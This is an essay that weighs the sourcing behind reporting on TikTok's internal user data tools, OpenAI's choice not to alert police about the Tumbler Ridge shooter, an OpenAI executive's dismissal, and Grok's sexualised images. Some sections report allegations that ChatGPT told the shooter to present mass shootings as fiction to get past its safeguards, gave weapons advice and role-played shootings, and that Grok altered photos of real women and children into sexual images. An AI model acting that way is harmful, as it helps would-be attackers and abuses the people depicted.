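Whether TikTok's algorithm favoured one side is a separate question that takes test accounts to answer. *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* describes 323 experiments from the same campaign. Bots spent a day watching up to 400 videos that favoured either the Democrats or the Republicans, then six days recording what TikTok recommended. Other bots skipped the first day, to imitate people with no political interest. The researchers started a new set of 21 accounts every week from April 30 until the day before the election, so they could compare partisan feeds with neutral ones repeatedly as the campaign went on.

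## Insiders, outside researchers and court filings on TikTok, OpenAI and xAI

Learning what TikTok's employees can see about a user takes someone who has worked there, because test accounts record only what the app shows the user. Wells and Tau (2023), in *TikTok Tracked Users Who Watched Gay Content, Prompting Employee Complaints*, cited former employees who described an internal dashboard listing people who watched videos the company had tagged as LGBT. Maskell, in *TikTok reportedly monitored users who watched LGBTQ content*, dated the staff's access to 2020 and 2021. According to The Washington Times (2023), the former employees said that colleagues in China could see the data and had at one time controlled who could use the dashboard. Some staff feared that someone could use the list for blackmail.

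TikTok had sorted users by what they watched to increase engagement, and any company that recommends videos does something similar. The employees objected to letting staff look up the results. TikTok told the Journal that it had restricted access, and by 2024 it said it had deleted the dashboard. TikTok thus acknowledged that the dashboard existed, but the claims about control from China still depend on unnamed sources.

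A later court filing, from July 2024, gave the story some indirect support. In it, the American government defended the law that would force a sale of TikTok and described a search tool inside Lark, the company's internal messaging system. Employees in the United States and China could use the tool to gather information on users' views on subjects such as abortion and religion, according to Fortune (2024). This was a different tool from the one in the story, and the claim came from one side in a lawsuit.

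In January 2024 Wells reported on Project Texas, TikTok's plan to keep American users' data away from its Chinese parent company, ByteDance, by storing it on servers run by the American firm Oracle. She discussed her findings on the Journal's podcast, in *TikTok Is Struggling to Wall-Off U.S. User Data* (2024). Several employees said they had sent unsecured data outside the approved channels to other parts of TikTok and to ByteDance, according to the Washington Examiner's *Chinese parent company still accessing US TikTok user data and tweaking algorithm*. The Project Texas team assigned to check the algorithm for Chinese interference also struggled to keep up with ByteDance staff's constant changes to it.

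TikTok's own statements partly support this. That April, a spokesperson told Fortune (2024) that the secure servers had been ready since January 2023 but that the company was still isolating American data on them, and gave no completion date. *Has TikTok Implemented Project Texas?* (Perault, 2024) describes on-the-record briefings the company gave outsiders about its progress. The employees described transfers to ByteDance, and none of this shows that data reached the Chinese government.

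Wells was covering AI companies by the end of 2025. A Cairn University library listing credits her, Meghan Bobrowsky and Berber Jin with a December 15 article about OpenAI shortening its vesting period, the time new hires must stay before they start to own their shares. Horwitz, not Wells, wrote the Journal's April 2025 investigation of Meta's chatbots, which held sexual conversations with users who said they were minors.

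### The Tumbler Ridge article

On February 10, 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar, who was 18, killed her mother and brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia. She went on to kill five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, then killed herself. At least 25 people were injured.

Later that month, The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Employees Raised Alarms About Canada Shooting Suspect Months Ago* (2026) reported that Van Rootselaar had spent several days in June 2025 describing scenarios involving gun violence to ChatGPT. An automated review system flagged the conversations, and about a dozen employees debated what to do. Some took her writing as a sign of possible real violence and urged the company's leaders to alert Canadian police, but the leaders decided against it. OpenAI banned the account and told nobody outside the company until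 after the shooting, when it contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP).

The copy of this article in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, has no byline. A follow-up the Journal published in May carries only Wells's byline and is stronger evidence that she worked on the story.

In the article, an OpenAI spokeswoman confirmed on the record that the company had considered calling the police, banned the account and judged that the case did not meet its criteria. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) also reported the flag and the ban, based on the company's own account. The article's description of the staff debate came entirely from "people familiar with the matter". Readers cannot tell whether those people took part in the debate or heard about it afterwards, or whether they were on the losing side. Fortune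 (2026) still cited the Journal when it described the debate two months later.

### When OpenAI calls the police

OpenAI told the Journal that when users express an intent to harm others, it sends the conversations to human reviewers, who can refer a user to the police. The threshold for a referral was a "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others". Because the risk had to be imminent as well as credible, someone who seemed quite likely to hurt people at some unknown time would not qualify.

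About eight months passed between the flagged conversations and the shooting, so an attack may not have been imminent in June, and OpenAI's leaders may have applied their rule correctly. But that is a reason to doubt the rule, because a test of imminence works poorly for people who plan attacks slowly, and those are the people police would have the most time to stop.

The company defended its high threshold by saying it had to weigh the risk of violence against users' privacy and the distress that an unnecessary police visit causes people and their families. This is a serious argument, because real attackers are rare. Suppose one in 10,000 users under review was planning an attack, and reviewers judged 99% of cases correctly (both figures are invented). Among a million users, they would catch 99 of the 100 attackers but also report about 10,000 harmless people.

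The argument is much weaker for a case like Van Rootselaar's. Software had already flagged her conversations, and a dozen employees had found them worrying enough to argue about. Dangerous people are presumably far more common among the few users singled out this way than among users in general. OpenAI also made few referrals, typically 15 to 30 a year, according to Inshorts' *OpenAI staff flagged violent users, it failed to report them*, a digest of the Journal's reporting. Ten times the upper figure would still be fewer than one a day. Staff pressed for more referrals, while the legal team argued for users' privacy.

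Police had been to Van Rootselaar's home several times over mental-health concerns and had temporarily removed guns from it, which the conversations alone may not have revealed. If OpenAI had reported the conversations, police could have considered them alongside that history. It is much less certain that a report would have prevented the shooting, because the police already knew about her and the shooting still happened.

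Wells reported on the subject again in May 2026. Her sources said OpenAI employees had warned internally about failures to alert the police when users described plans for real-world violence. She also reported that ChatGPT gave advice on weapons and role-played mass shootings. If her sources were right, the June 2025 decision was part of a wider dispute over policy.

### Lawsuits and the chat logs

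In April Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in a letter to the town, published by its local newspaper, Tumbler RidgeLines, that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the authorities. The apology confirms the central fact of the Journal's article but does not settle why OpenAI's leaders decided as they did. The company had banned Van Rootselaar instead of referring her to the authorities, but it has said that she then opened a second account and kept using ChatGPT.

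Families of the victims sued OpenAI and Altman in federal court in Northern California. Chiang (2026) reported in September, in *OpenAI faces 30 new lawsuits from witnesses to mass shooting*, that staff and students from the school were adding 30 cases to the seven already there. David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, blamed OpenAI for the new suits, saying it had walked away from mediation. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said the company would "continue to engage in good faith" (The Canadian Press, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*, 2026). The province has since sued too, and the plaintiffs allege negligence.

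OpenAI filed dozens of motions to dismiss. It argued that the cases belonged in British Columbia because the witnesses and records were there and because the cases raised questions about the province's police, mental-health treatment, gun rules and schools, according to Weichel (2026) in *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*. The evidence about the shooter and the attack is in British Columbia, but the evidence about the decision Wells and the Journal reported, including who argued for a referral and why the leaders refused, is more likely to be at OpenAI's headquarters in California.

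OpenAI has been resisting scrutiny in British Columbia too. In October, it asked the B.C. Supreme Court to review an order from the province's privacy commissioner to produce documents for an investigation, The Canadian Press reported in *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026). The challenge makes it harder to accept OpenAI's appeal to the province's interest in understanding what happened, although a company can reasonably prefer a province's courts and still think one of its regulators has asked for too much.

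Mother Jones, an American magazine, reported in September that ChatGPT had told Van Rootselaar in their conversations how to get around its safeguards by presenting mass shootings as fictional or hypothetical. The Canadian government said the report raised "serious questions" about OpenAI (Vennavally-Rao, 2026, *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI*). In November the magazine's Mark Follman, citing several unnamed sources, reported that the chatbot had called an ammunition device Van Rootselaar made with a 3D printer "super cute" and later advised her on improving it. The Journal had reported in February that she claimed on social media to have printed a bullet cartridge.

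Mother Jones reported in September that ChatGPT had recommended fiction as a disguise. This also complicates the privacy argument, because OpenAI has to distinguish people who write violent fiction from people who intend violence.

Readers may soon be able to check much of this. On December 3, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ordered the release of the chat logs, which OpenAI and Altman had fought to keep sealed. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) described how she dealt with their arguments:

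- OpenAI cited the RCMP's continuing investigation, but the RCMP had not asked for the logs to be sealed.
- It cited British Columbia's privacy law. Corley called the reference "vague" and noted that nobody in the province had asserted a privacy interest, while the provincial government opposed sealing.
- It cited the Stored Communications Act, an American law against disclosing users' electronic communications, but failed to show that the law applies to ChatGPT.

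Corley set the release for December 8. It will exclude, for now, conversations with tactical or operational guidance on weapons and explosives, and the two sides have 14 days to meet about a narrow proposal for sealing them. She refused the plaintiffs' request to remove possible sexual content involving a minor. She wrote that a central issue in the cases is how ChatGPT responded to someone who identified herself as a minor with mental health problems, including its alleged answers to requests for violent sexual fantasies.

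The logs should help the public judge how alarming Van Rootselaar's messages were, and so whether the employees who reportedly wanted to call the police had good reason to. Only OpenAI's internal messages or sworn testimony from its staff could confirm that a dozen people took part in the debate and what any of them said.

### Ryan Beiermeister and adult mode

Wells and Sam Schechner again relied on unnamed sources for an article about Ryan Beiermeister, OpenAI's vice president of product policy. OpenAI fired Beiermeister in early January 2026, after a leave of absence, according to the Journal's text as republished by The Currency. The company told her the firing was related to her alleged sexual discrimination against a male colleague. Beiermeister told the Journal it was "absolutely false" that she had discriminated against anyone.

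Before she lost her job, Beiermeister opposed "adult mode", a planned version of ChatGPT that would allow erotic content. Altman announced it in October 2025. Gizmodo noted that the Journal relied on anonymous sources for the order of events. Beiermeister had also created a peer-mentorship programme at the company.

The article establishes that OpenAI gave discrimination as its reason for dismissing Beiermeister and that she denies it, but not that she discriminated against anyone or that OpenAI dismissed her for opposing adult mode. The timing is weak evidence of retaliation, because objecting to risky products is part of a head of product policy's job, and almost any dismissal date would have followed some disagreement. OpenAI's explanation is no easier to check, because the colleague's complaint, the findings of any investigation and the names of the people who made the decision are not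 public.

The Journal's headline described the executive as an opponent of adult mode whom OpenAI had fired for sexual discrimination. Readers could take the company's allegation as fact, or infer that she was really fired for opposing adult mode. "Fired after a discrimination claim she denies" would have been fairer to her and just as short.

### Grok and Ashley St. Clair

In January 2026, Wells covered sexualised images made by Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's AI company, xAI. In late December, users of the social network X had begun asking Grok to alter photographs of real women and children by removing their clothes or putting them in bikinis and sexual poses. Grok posted the results on X, where outsiders could count them. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, reported that The New York Times and the Center for Countering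 Digital Hate, a campaign group, had separately estimated that Grok made at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women.

These estimates depend on what the researchers counted as sexualised, but two groups made them separately using the same public source. Nobody outside OpenAI could check private conversations with ChatGPT in this way.

By January 9, only paying users could generate images with Grok. Lawmakers and victims called the limit "insulting" and "not effective", according to a Fortune headline. The limit would reduce the number of people who could make such images, but it alone did not stop subscribers from making them. Five days later, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation of xAI and urged it to act immediately, Bloomberg Law reported in *Musk's xAI Faces California AG Probe Over Grok Sexual Images* (2026).

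Wells also covered a lawsuit against xAI by Ashley St. Clair, a writer and influencer who has a young son with Musk. Grok had made images of St. Clair bent over and wearing dental floss, and another of her on fire, according to The Washington Post's *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*. She told the Post that Musk could stop the abuse single-handedly but had refused to. She also said he had often shown her his messages to xAI's engineers about what Grok should do.

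St. Clair spoke under her own name, so readers can consider her interests, which they can't do with the unnamed people who described OpenAI's internal debate. She was in a custody dispute with Musk at the time, which gave her a reason to present him badly, but her relationship with him also gave her a view of his work that few outsiders had. Readers can judge the images without relying on her word, but her claim that Musk was closely involved in Grok's programming is harder to test. The best evidence for it would be the messages she says he showed her.

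The Post also reported that Grok's average daily downloads between January 1 and 19 were 72% higher than in the same period in December. That suggests the company gained users during the scandal, though the publicity may have attracted people who had no interest in making such images.
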